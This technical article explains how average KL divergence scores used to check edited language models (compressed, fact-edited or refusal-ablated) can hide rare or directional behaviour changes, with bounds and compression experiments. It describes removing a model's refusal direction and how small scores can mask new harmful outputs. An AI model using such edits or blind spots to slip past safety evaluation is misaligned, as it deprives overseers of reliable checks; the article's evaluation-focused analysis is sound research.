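# Why aggregate divergence scores can hide systematic behavioural drift in edited language models

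## Weight edits and the divergence scores used to check them

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. People often change those weights afterwards to make the model smaller, correct a fact, stop it refusing requests or teach it a new task. They usually want everything else about the model to stay the same. Many reports use a single number, the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the edited model's outputs and the original's, as evidence that nothing else changed.

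A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it uses the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 150,000 entries or more. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which together form the next-token distribution. The software running the model then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

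A weight edit is any change to the parameters of a trained model, and the reference model is the model before the edit. Compression reduces the memory or computation needed to run a model. Quantization does this by storing the weights at lower precision, for example 4 bits each instead of 16, and pruning does it by setting unimportant weights to zero. Fact editing alters a small set of weights to change the model's answer to a particular question. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that changes the employer of a man named Watts Humphrey from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some behaviours, such as refusal, depend largely on one direction in the space of the model's internal activations, and an editor can change the weights so that they no longer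 write anything along that direction. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, often of one narrow kind.

### Definitions

Write $p_t(v)$ for the probability that the reference model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ for the edited model's. The KL divergence at that position is

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, because it weights each token by the reference model's probability. Most of the weight therefore falls on tokens that the reference model would often produce.

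Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event, which works out as half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|\,p_t(v)-q_t(v)\,\right|$$

A flip is a position where the most probable token is no longer the same. Over $T$ positions the flip rate is

$$\mathrm{flip} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max p_t \neq \arg\max q_t\right]$$

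Some studies use the word for whole answers that change, or for answers that go from right to wrong and back. Those counts can't be compared with token counts.

Suppose a model can answer only yes or no, and an edit lowers the probability of yes from 0.55 to 0.45. The preferred answer changes from yes to no. Total variation is 0.10, and the KL divergence is 0.55 ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.55) = 0.110 − 0.090 = 0.020 nats. If the edit had instead lowered the probability of yes from 0.95 to 0.85, total variation would still be 0.10 and the preferred answer would still be yes, but the KL divergence would be 0.051 nats, about two and a half times as large.

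An aggregate divergence score averages divergence values over tokens, prompts or both. The test panel is the set of prompts or texts included in the average.

To average divergence over a longer text, evaluators use teacher forcing, in which both models read the same fixed text instead of generating their own. The software records both models' distributions at every position. If each model wrote its own continuation, the texts would differ from the first mismatched token onward, and later distributions would be predictions about different sentences. The fixed text can be an existing document or an answer that the reference model wrote earlier.

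### Three ways of computing the score

Researchers who remove refusal usually compute the divergence score on harmless prompts, at the first answer position. The original and edited models both read the whole prompt, and the score compares their predictions for only the first token of the reply. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a version from Arditi and colleagues (2024). The procedure computes a candidate direction for every layer and for several token positions. It then picks the candidate whose removal leaves the lowest refusal rate on harmful prompts, from those that keep the average KL divergence on harmless prompts below 0.1 nats and meet other conditions. The limit is meant to exclude directions that "excessively alter model behavior on benign prompts". The harmless prompts are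 32 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests.

That average excludes harmful prompts by design, since the edit should change the answers to those. It also excludes everything after the first token of the reply, so it can miss a contradiction between two replies that both open with "The". A set of 32 everyday requests may also not include the questions that would reveal a change in, say, truthfulness. And because the limit applies to the mean, a single prompt could account for nearly all of the 3.2 nats allowed across the 32 prompts.

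Compression work usually averages divergence over every token of a fixed text. The *Perplexity* documentation for llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running compressed models, describes the procedure. The program first runs the full-precision model on the test portion of WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, and saves its logits (37 GiB for Llama 3). It then runs the compressed model on the same text and computes the mean KL divergence and the share of positions where both models have the same top token. For Llama 3 8B in a common 4-bit format, the documentation gives 0.031 nats and 91.9 percent, so the top token changed at about 8 percent of positions. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) also takes its main score from WikiText, with 512 tokens of context. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio,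 2026) mostly scores models on answers that the reference model wrote to the panel's prompts, which is closer to actual use.

This protocol covers far more positions than the refusal screen, but none are from text the edited model wrote. When the model generates freely, a flipped token becomes part of the context for every later token, and Felicio acknowledges that per-position statistics do not show how changed decisions compound. An encyclopaedia also contains few requests and hardly any situations where a model might refuse, flatter or mislead someone. When the panel consists of prompts and replies, an average over all positions includes prompt tokens that the model never has to produce, so Nikolić and colleagues also report a version that counts only reply tokens.

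Researchers who edit facts in a language model want to know whether an edit has also affected other facts. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's employer, for example, the model should still answer "Where does Mike work?" as it did before. Researchers used to check the edited model against an answer key. Liu and colleagues instead compute the KL divergence between the models before and after the edit, at the last token of the unrelated query. They don't score the later tokens of the answer because those scores would partly reflect ordinary fluency. Once the model has produced "Massachusetts", "Institute of Technology" is likely to follow whatever the question was.

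Divergence scores computed only at the last position of the prompt miss everything after the first word of the answer. If an edit turned "University of Chicago" into "University of Michigan", the distribution over the opening word might hardly change. Liu and colleagues note in their limitations that the last position does not capture longer-range dependencies or alternative valid continuations, but they consider this acceptable for a simple measure. It may well be acceptable for ranking editing methods, but such scores are weaker evidence that a model's other knowledge is intact.

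### Why the score is popular

KL divergence needs no labels because the reference model supplies the standard of comparison. Any text can therefore serve as a panel, including questions with no agreed answer. The score also takes little work to compute, since a teacher-forced pass over a fixed text involves no generation or grading. Nikolić and colleagues point out that volunteers have published hundreds of compressed versions of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and that running a full benchmark suite on each would be very expensive.

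KL divergence can also detect changes that accuracy misses. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 fact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at five settings of the parameter that protects unrelated knowledge. As they weakened the protection by a factor of ten thousand, the KL divergence on unrelated queries rose steadily from 0.015 to 0.552 nats. Accuracy against the answer key stayed between 22 and 24 percent throughout, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the setting made no difference.

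Much of that sensitivity comes from covering the whole vocabulary. Accuracy depends only on which option ranks first, so an answer can lose probability without changing the accuracy figure until another answer overtakes it. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives this as the reason for comparing full next-token distributions when evaluating quantized models.

Direct evidence also links very low scores with undamaged abilities. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that used graded amounts of noise to move models progressively further from their originals. All the models kept their baseline accuracy on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval tasks as long as the KL divergence stayed below 0.01, and accuracy fell as the divergence grew beyond that. This is good evidence that the score detects general damage, but weaker evidence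 about behaviour in the wider sense, because the noise had no particular target and the tasks all measure competence.

### Numerical pitfalls

A reported divergence depends partly on how the software computed it, and this matters more the closer the two models are. If two distributions differ by a small relative amount δ, their KL divergence is of the order of δ². Most code computes it by summing larger positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so the rounding errors in those terms can exceed the true result. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, compared a small Qwen model with two 8-bit copies of itself on 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2. In 16-bit arithmetic, the standard KL function of PyTorch, the most common machine-learning library, understated the mean by 19.0 percent for one copy and 4.4 percent for the other. It returned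 negative values, which are mathematically impossible, on 30.2 and 12.3 percent of the tokens. Computing the divergence directly from the logits helped much more than repairing the function, because the probabilities going into the function had already lost too much precision.

Divergence scores also have a noise floor. Yang and colleagues ran the same model with and without a cache of earlier computations, and in the 16-bit format BF16 they found a true divergence of about 0.001 nats between the two runs. In the llama.cpp tables, an unedited copy of Llama 3 8B scores 0.00055 nats, only because the program rounds the saved reference logits to save disk space. An 8-bit copy scores 0.00136, not far above that. Flip rates have a similar problem. BF16 logits are coarsely rounded, and Felicio found that the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16 percent of greedy decoding steps.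 For the smallest edits, such ties account for most of the flips.

These details would matter little for a score near 0.1 nats, but they matter when comparing two edits that are both nearly lossless. *SHq* (2026), a paper on quantization, reports such comparisons carefully. It runs the last layer and the softmax in 32-bit precision and gives KL in thousandths of a nat. It also does not interpret differences below about 3 percent between single configurations, because one of the algorithms it compares produces a slightly different model on a different type of graphics card.

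Keeping only the most probable tokens saves storage but can distort a score more seriously. Nikolić and colleagues report that a full distribution for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B takes about 485 KB per position, while a record of the top 60 tokens takes 480 bytes. The distortion depends on how the remaining tokens are treated. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that if they are merged into a single entry, the score never exceeds the true divergence. In practice, Felicio found that the full-vocabulary KL was larger than the score from the top 64 tokens plus a merged remainder by a median of only 0.3 percent.

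The other option is to drop the remainder and rescale the top tokens so that they add up to one. *RELAY* (2026) shows what goes missing. Let $K$ be the set of top tokens, and let $a$ and $b$ be the total probability that the reference model and the edited model give to it. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \left[a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right] + a\,\ell_K + (1-a)\,\ell_{\text{rest}}$$

where $\ell_K$ and $\ell_{\text{rest}}$ are the divergences within each group after rescaling. A score made from $\ell_K$ alone omits the bracket. If an edit cut the top group's total from 0.9 to 0.6 and left the proportions inside the group unchanged, the rescaled score would be exactly zero, although the full divergence would be at least 0.226 nats. Nikolić and colleagues rescale each model's distribution over its own top tokens and charge a fixed penalty for any token missing from the edited model's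 list. That catches large displacements, but when the two lists coincide their formula reduces to plain rescaling.

### The question

The claim that an edit preserves behaviour covers many behaviours, including how often the model answers correctly, refuses, or agrees with a mistaken user, on the prompts that people will actually send. The divergence score is a single average over one test panel. A small score limits how far the probabilities can have moved at the positions in the average, but it doesn't show the direction in which they moved, and it gives no information about prompts outside the panel.

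A reference model might give "yes" a probability of 0.5 on each of 100 yes/no questions. One edit lowers that probability to 0.45 on every question. This is a directional shift, a change that moves many answers the same way. Another edit lowers it to 0.45 on fifty questions and raises it to 0.55 on the other fifty, an unsystematic change whose effects cancel when the probabilities are averaged. Both edits have an average divergence of 0.005 nats per question, but the first reduces the expected number of yes answers from 50 to 45, while the second leaves it at 50.

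## What a small KL divergence does and does not rule out

A small KL divergence between two models limits how much they can differ in the probability of any event that depends only on the outcome, such as the next token being "yes" or being one of twenty words that often open a refusal. Pinsker's inequality sets this limit at the square root of half the divergence, measured in nats. If two distributions are 0.01 nats apart, no event's probability can differ by more than about 7 percentage points.

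### The limit on a single probability

Let $P$ be the reference model's distribution and $Q$ the edited model's, and let some event have probability $a$ under $P$ and $b$ under $Q$. Sorting the outcomes into two groups, according to whether the event happens, can only lower the divergence, because it ignores any differences inside each group. This gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\;\ge\;a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

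The right-hand side is zero when $b=a$, and its slope as $b$ changes is $(b-a)/[b(1-b)]$. The product $b(1-b)$ never exceeds 1/4, so the slope is at least four times the distance between $a$ and $b$. Adding up the slope on the way from $a$ to $b$ gives at least $2(b-a)^2$, and therefore

$$|b-a|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

The argument works for every event, so the same limit applies to total variation. It also applies to the average total variation over a panel of prompts, because the mean of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the mean. Individual prompts can still exceed the limit as long as others stay well below it.

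Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for events with a probability around 50 percent, where $b(1-b)$ is close to 1/4. For rare events it is loose, and solving the first formula for $b$ gives a tighter bound. The table below shows this bound for three scores. The first, 0.01 nats, is roughly where accuracy began to fall in the noise experiment described earlier. The second, 0.034, comes from *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a study of a Qwen model after an edit that removed refusal. The third, 0.1, is the limit Arditi and colleagues set for such edits.

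| Divergence (nats) | Largest change in any probability | Highest new rate of a behaviour that the reference model shows 1% of the time | Highest new rate of a behaviour that it never shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 points | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.034 | 13 points | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 22 points | 12.8% | 9.5% |

The last two columns matter more than the first for harmful behaviours, which are usually rare. At 0.01 nats, a behaviour can triple from 1 percent to 3.1 percent, and one that never occurred can appear in one reply out of a hundred. An extra 1 percent of replies is harmless if they only open with "Sure", but unacceptable if they recommend a dangerous dose of a drug.

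### Averages of scores and amounts

Some behaviour is a matter of amount, such as the length of a reply or the score that a reward model (a model trained to rate replies) gives it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a limit on how far the mean of such a quantity $X$ can move:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_Q X-\mathbb{E}_P X\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

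This version of the divergence has the edited model first. The condition is that $X$ is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, which means that

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_P\, e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}_P X)}\le \lambda^2\sigma^2/2 \quad\text{for every } \lambda$$

Roughly speaking, extreme values must be about as rare as they are in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, or rarer.

Any quantity with a fixed range meets this condition, because Hoeffding's lemma, which the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves, shows that a quantity between $l$ and $h$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=(h-l)/2$. Its mean can then change by at most the range times the square root of KL/2. For something that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the model refused, this limit is Pinsker's inequality again. For a grade between 0 and 10, a divergence of 0.01 nats allows the mean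 to change by up to about 0.7.

The limit gets less useful as the range grows. If replies can have up to 4,000 tokens, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows their mean length to change by up to 283 tokens, which could double the length of a typical short answer. A smaller $\sigma$ would tighten the limit, but it would need to be justified from the actual distribution of lengths. Mroueh points out that most reward models have no fixed range, because their last layer can output any number. For sub-gamma tails, which are somewhat heavier than a bell curve's, the limit on the change in the mean has an extra term proportional to the KL itself.

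### Heavy tails

A small KL divergence puts no limit on the mean when the reference distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any such reference, another distribution can have a mean as large as one likes and a divergence from the reference as small as one likes.

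Their proof moves a little probability into the tail. Choose a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$, and write $\bar F(t)$ for the reference probability of exceeding $t$. The new distribution exceeds $t$ with probability $c/t$, and keeps the original proportions above and below the threshold. Since a share $c/t$ of the outcomes now lies above $t$, the mean rises by at least about $c$. The divergence is at most about

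$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed distribution, $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the product goes to zero as the threshold rises. The constant $c$ was arbitrary, so we can let it grow slowly with $t$, and the mean then goes to infinity while the divergence still goes to zero.

Suppose the reference distribution gives values above $x$ a probability of $x^{-3}$ for every $x$ above 1, so that its mean is 1.5. An edit that puts a probability of one in ten thousand on values above 100,000 raises the mean to 16.5, with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. An edit that puts a probability of one in a hundred million on values above ten billion raises the mean to about 150, with a divergence of 0.0000005 nats. Judged by divergence, as is usual, the second edit looks like a far smaller change, although it raises the mean by about ten times as much.

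Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give an example in which selection introduces extreme values. A procedure draws $n$ heavy-tailed numbers, keeps the largest with probability $1/\ln n$, and otherwise keeps one at random. The KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the numbers never exceeds about 1 nat. But with tails of the form $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, the expected value of the chosen number keeps growing with $n$. It is about 10 for a thousand draws and 17 for a million, compared with 2 for a random pick.

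As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an order $\alpha$ above 1:

$$D_\alpha(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_x Q(x)^{\alpha}P(x)^{1-\alpha}$$

Rényi divergence approaches KL as its order $\alpha$ approaches 1, and larger orders give more weight to outcomes that have become many times more probable. In the example above, the edit with a KL of 0.0024 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 16 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi divergence keeps the mean finite for a wide class of heavy-tailed quantities. Their bound rules out an unlimited change in the mean, but it can't be used to show that the change is small, because it contains constants that remain even when the divergence is zero.

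It is unclear how often this problem arises with real language models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of token sequences and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They prove that, when the tails are light, the mean must return to its original value as the divergence goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues also found that common reward models were roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they made the tails heavier on purpose for some of their experiments. Rates of refusal, agreement or falsehood can't be heavy-tailed, since they lie between 0 and 1. The argument matters most for quantities such as money, and Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose returns would naturally have heavy tails.

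### Two edits with the same score

Pinsker's limit holds for yes/no answers, but it doesn't distinguish the directional edit from the unsystematic one in the earlier example with 100 questions. In a larger panel, the reference model answers "yes" to each of 1,000 questions with a probability of 50 percent. The unsystematic edit moves each probability up or down by 5 points at random, and the directional edit moves every one up by 5 points. Both edits again have the same divergence on every question, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(4\times 0.55\times 0.45)=0.005$ nats. Total variation is also 5 points in both cases, so replacing KL with total variation would not distinguish them either.

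After the unsystematic edit, the expected number of "yes" answers will usually be within 3 of 500, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. After the directional edit, it is 550. If the model samples its answers, the count varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 16. The reference model has a 5 percent chance of giving more than 525 "yes" answers, and the unsystematic edit leaves that chance about the same. The directional edit raises it to 94 percent, even though it makes no single answer more than 5 percentage points more likely.

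Greedy decoding, which always picks the more probable answer, widens the gap. The model then outputs "yes" about 500 times after the unsystematic edit and 1,000 times after the directional one. This is an extreme case, since real questions would not all start at exactly 50 percent, but results get closer to it as more questions start near 50 percent.

### Why an average can miss a change

The most basic problem is that the panel may not include the prompts that the edit affects. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* measured 0.034 nats on ordinary prompts, but tested for a change in behaviour on questions about popular misconceptions. A small divergence on the first group puts no mathematical limit on the divergence on the second, so an edit could reverse every answer to one kind of question and still score exactly zero on a panel without that kind.

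A small panel is likely to have such gaps even when the evaluator draws it at random from real use. If 1 percent of prompts are affected, a random panel of 32 has a 72 percent chance of containing none of them. A panel needs about 300 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A better panel solves this problem completely, provided the evaluator knows which kind of prompt matters or happens to sample it.

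Even when the panel includes affected prompts, averaging can hide the change. If 1 percent of the prompts have a divergence of 1 nat and the rest have none, the average is 0.01 nats. A divergence of 1 nat is large enough for an answer's probability to fall from 95 percent to 29 percent. The average would also be 0.01 nats if every prompt had a divergence of 0.01 nats, but then no probability could have changed by more than about 7 percentage points.

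By Markov's inequality (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*), the share of prompts with a divergence of at least $x$ is at most the average divergence divided by $x$. With an average of 0.01 nats, up to 10 percent of prompts can be at 0.1 nats or more, or up to 1 percent at 1 nat or more. A panel of test prompts helps if it includes enough prompts of each kind and the evaluator reports each kind separately. Enlarging the panel in the same proportions does not help, because the affected prompts are still 1 percent of it.

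Dilution also happens within a single reply. Suppose the reference model writes a 300-token assessment of whether a payment is legitimate, and the verdict depends on one word. An edit lowers the probability of that word from 95 percent to 5 percent and raises the probability of its opposite from 5 percent to 95 percent, which almost certainly reverses the verdict. The divergence at that token is 2.65 nats, but if the other 299 tokens are unaffected, the average over the reply is 0.009 nats per token.

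Teacher forcing makes this more likely because the edited model continues from the original verdict, even though it would have chosen the other one. Its predictions for the explanation that follows may therefore closely match the reference model's. Felicio found that a few tokens account for most of the divergence in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where much of each solution is routine. Adding more payment questions would not reveal the changed verdict, since each would also average 0.009. The evaluator has to score the decisive token separately, or let the edited model write its own reply and check the verdict.

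The last problem is that KL doesn't show which way the probabilities moved. Its formula ignores what the outcomes mean, so swapping the labels "yes" and "no" on any question leaves that question's divergence unchanged. This is why the two edits to the 1,000 questions have the same score. A better panel can't help, because in that example all the prompts are already relevant, nothing dilutes the average, and each answer is a single token. The evaluator needs to record the direction of each change, which requires deciding beforehand which answers count as agreement, refusal or falsehood.

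Several of these problems can occur together. A shift of 5 percentage points in one direction on 10 percent of the prompts would produce an average KL divergence of 0.0005 nats, which is below the noise floor of about 0.001 nats that Yang and colleagues found in 16-bit arithmetic. Counting "yes" answers on a large enough set of those prompts would still easily reveal the shift.

### From one token to a whole reply

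Most reported scores are averages per token, but people usually care about whole replies. The chain rule connects the two. If $P$ and $Q$ are now the distributions of complete replies to a prompt, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\left[\mathrm{KL}_t\right]$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$ and the reference model wrote it. The divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

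At 5 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 158 percentage points, which is no limit at all. The inequality stops being informative at 2 nats, or after 200 such tokens. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists an alternative for larger divergences, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$$

For 5 nats this comes to 99.7 points, so a behaviour could go from almost never to almost always.

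An edited model can often make false claims even when its divergence from the reference model is a constant 0.01 nats per token. For example, it could copy the reference model except that, at every token, it has a 1 percent chance of starting a false claim that the reference model would never start. On text that the reference model wrote, the divergence at every position is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Over 500 tokens, the chance that the edited model makes at least one such claim is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent.

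A guarantee about whole replies would need a far smaller score. To keep the probability of any behaviour in a 500-token reply from changing by more than 7 percentage points, the total divergence must be no more than 0.01 nats, or 0.00002 nats per token. That is a fiftieth of the noise floor, so a per-token average computed in 16-bit arithmetic can't provide the guarantee.

A large total doesn't show that behaviour has changed, either. Kwa and colleagues use another form of the chain rule, which splits the divergence of whole replies into two parts. Let $L$ be a label that describes a reply, such as whether it is a refusal. Then

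$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathrm{KL}(P_L\,\|\,Q_L)+\mathbb{E}_{L\sim P}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P(\cdot\mid L)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid L))\right]$$

The first term is the change in how often each label occurs, and the second is the change in wording among replies with the same label. If refusals go from 5 to 6 percent, the first term is only 0.001 nats, and differences in wording would account for nearly all of a 5-nat total. If refusals fall from 95 to 1 percent, the first term is 4.2 nats, and wording would account for the other 0.8. Both edits could have the same total and the same average per token. To distinguish the two edits, an evaluator has to generate replies from both models and label them.

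The sum is exact only when the contexts are sampled from the reference model. Evaluators who use encyclopaedia articles, or replies the reference model generated by greedy decoding, are averaging over other contexts. Multiplying that average by the length of a reply roughly estimates the total but does not strictly bound the behaviour of sampled replies.

### The two orders of the divergence

KL is not symmetric. It weights outcomes by the probabilities of the model that comes first, so the order makes a large difference for behaviours that one of the models hardly ever shows. Evaluations of edited models, including those by both Felicio and Liu and colleagues, usually put the reference model $P$ first, which gives the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$. Felicio chose this order to study how compression disturbs the reference model's own decisions. Reinforcement learning usually uses the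 reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, as a penalty that keeps the model in training close to its starting point.

| Change in a behaviour's rate | Forward KL (reference first) | Reverse KL (edited first) |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from one in a million to 1% | 0.010 nats | 0.082 nats |
| Falls from 1% to one in a million | 0.082 nats | 0.010 nats |

The forward KL gives little weight to a new behaviour because the reference model hardly ever shows it. The 0.010 nats come from everything else becoming 1 percent less likely, so the figure stays at about 0.01 however improbable the new behaviour was before. In the reverse KL, a behaviour whose probability rises from $p$ to a much larger $r$ contributes about $r\ln(r/p)$, which increases without limit as $p$ gets smaller.

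Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model scores highly. The best one they found is an extreme example, because Llama 2-chat would produce it with a probability of only about $e^{-1340}$. A model that wrote this sequence in 1 percent of its replies and otherwise behaved like Llama 2-chat would have a reverse KL of 13.35 nats but a forward KL of 0.01 nats. Forward KL, the usual evaluation score, is therefore less sensitive than reverse KL to rare new behaviour, which is often what people worry an edit will cause.

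The forward KL is more sensitive to lost behaviour than the reverse KL. A common way to improve replies without changing the weights is to generate $n$ of them and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. Mroueh derives both divergences for this method. When no two replies have the same score and the scores vary continuously, the reverse KL is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ and the forward KL is $n-1-\ln n$. With 100 replies, these are 3.6 and 94.4 nats. The forward KL is so high because the method nearly eliminates replies that the reference model often gives. A reply from the worse half is kept only if all 100 are from that half, which has probability $2^{-100}$.

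The order of the KL divergence also affects what a small score guarantees about means. Mroueh shows that either order can limit the change in a quantity's mean, but under different assumptions about tails. The reverse KL requires the quantity to be sub-Gaussian under the reference model. The forward KL requires it to be sub-Gaussian under the edited model, whose behaviour the evaluator is trying to measure. Without that assumption, an edited model could copy the reference model 99.9 percent of the time and write extremely long replies the other 0.1 percent. The forward KL would be at most 0.001 nats, however long those replies were. In practice, the maximum reply length limits how far the mean can grow.

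At a single position, evaluators can compute the KL divergence in both directions from the same pair of distributions with almost no extra computation. For whole replies, they also need text written by the edited model, because the chain rule for the reverse KL uses contexts from that model. If a strange behaviour starts in 1 percent of the edited model's replies, text from the reference model will rarely contain the beginning of it, and where the beginning is missing, no divergence computed on that text will measure what follows.

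### What a small score does guarantee

If the divergence is exactly zero after every possible text, the two models have identical next-token distributions and, by the chain rule, identical distributions over whole replies. Every behaviour, including those nobody has thought of, then occurs at the same rate in both models, provided the same software generates the replies. But no finite panel of texts can establish that the divergence is zero everywhere, and an edit that changes the weights almost always produces a divergence above zero after some text.

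A small average KL divergence limits directional shifts as well as unsystematic ones. In the example with 1,000 questions, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average probability of "yes" can't have changed by more than 5.01 percentage points. The directional edit changes it by 5, which is almost the maximum. The score can't show whether a 5-point shift took place, but it rules out a 10-point shift on those questions. Someone for whom a 5-point shift would be harmless could therefore rely on the score alone.

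The inequality also implies that the average KL must be at most $2d^2$ to exclude a change of more than $d$ in any average rate at the scored positions. That limit is 0.005 nats for a change of 5 percentage points and 0.0002 nats for 1 point. The noise floor of 0.001 nats in 16-bit arithmetic corresponds to 2.2 points, so KL may not be able to guarantee a much tighter limit at that precision.

The guarantee extends beyond the panel only if the panel is a random sample of the prompts that people will actually send, and it then has a margin of error. Total variation lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives that margin. With 95 percent confidence, the average total variation over all prompts exceeds the sample average by at most 22 percentage points for 32 prompts and 4 for 1,000. The margin for 32 prompts is about as large as the change that a score of 0.1 nats allows. KL has no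 upper limit, so the same calculation doesn't apply to it directly.

Because of the same relation, the score reliably detects severe damage. If an edit changes the share of responses to the panel's prompts that start with a given word by 30 percentage points, the average divergence at the first word must be at least 0.18 nats, even if no one was monitoring that word. An evaluator with a limit of 0.1 nats would reject the edit.

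## Compression experiments: how many decisions a divergence stands for

People who compress language models mostly check the result by measuring its accuracy on benchmarks. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that this check can miss many changed answers. They quantized chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families in six ways and tested them on seven standard benchmarks. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 points of the original, yet up to 13.6 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, 6.49 percent of answers from a 4-bit version of Llama 2 13B changed in this way, but its accuracy fell by only 0.14 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Dutta and colleagues did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the counts by another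 20 to 40 percent. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, found the same pattern in newer experiments with 2-bit to 8-bit models.

KL divergence tracked flips much better than accuracy did. When Dutta and colleagues ranked the compressed models by their KL on MMLU, they got almost the same order as when they ranked them by flips (a rank correlation of 0.981). KL also reflected damage that perplexity did not. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, based on the average log-probability it gives to the actual tokens. When Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B, perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level because the increases and decreases cancelled. Meanwhile, the KL divergence rose from 0 to 5.67 nats, and the share of tokens the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61 to 22 percent.

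A high rank correlation shows that flips increase with KL, but not how many flips a score of, say, 0.03 nats corresponds to, or whether that number is the same for another model or text. Felicio set out to measure this.

### The experiment

Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using nine methods. Three methods quantized the weights and three pruned them. Of the other three, one removed whole layers, one added random noise to the weights, and one stored the model's cache of earlier computations at lower precision.

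The texts came from five collections: GSM8K mathematics problems, MMLU questions, a mixture of GSM8K with MMLU questions in Portuguese, continuations of Wikipedia excerpts, and Wikipedia text itself. The reference model wrote the text that Felicio scored in every collection but the last. Felicio used teacher forcing and recorded KL divergence, total variation and flip rate. A flip here is a change in the top token, whereas Dutta and colleagues counted changes in whole answers.

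The 19 models and five collections gave 54 combinations of model and text. Felicio treats these combinations, rather than the 802 copies, as independent evidence because copies of the same model tested on the same text have much in common.

### Why flips grow as the square root of KL

Whether a token flips depends on the decision margin, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If an edit changes every logit by a small amount of order ε, the margin also changes by order ε, but the KL divergence grows as ε² because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed. If $\Delta z$ is the change in the logits, the divergence at one position is about half the variance of $\Delta z$, with each token weighted by its probability.

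In the earlier yes/no example, the probability of "yes" fell from 0.55 to 0.45. The margin moved by 0.4 nats, and the KL divergence was 0.020 nats. Halving the movement of the margin divides the KL divergence by four, so if the margin had moved half as far, "yes" would have fallen to 0.50 and the KL divergence would have been 0.005 nats.

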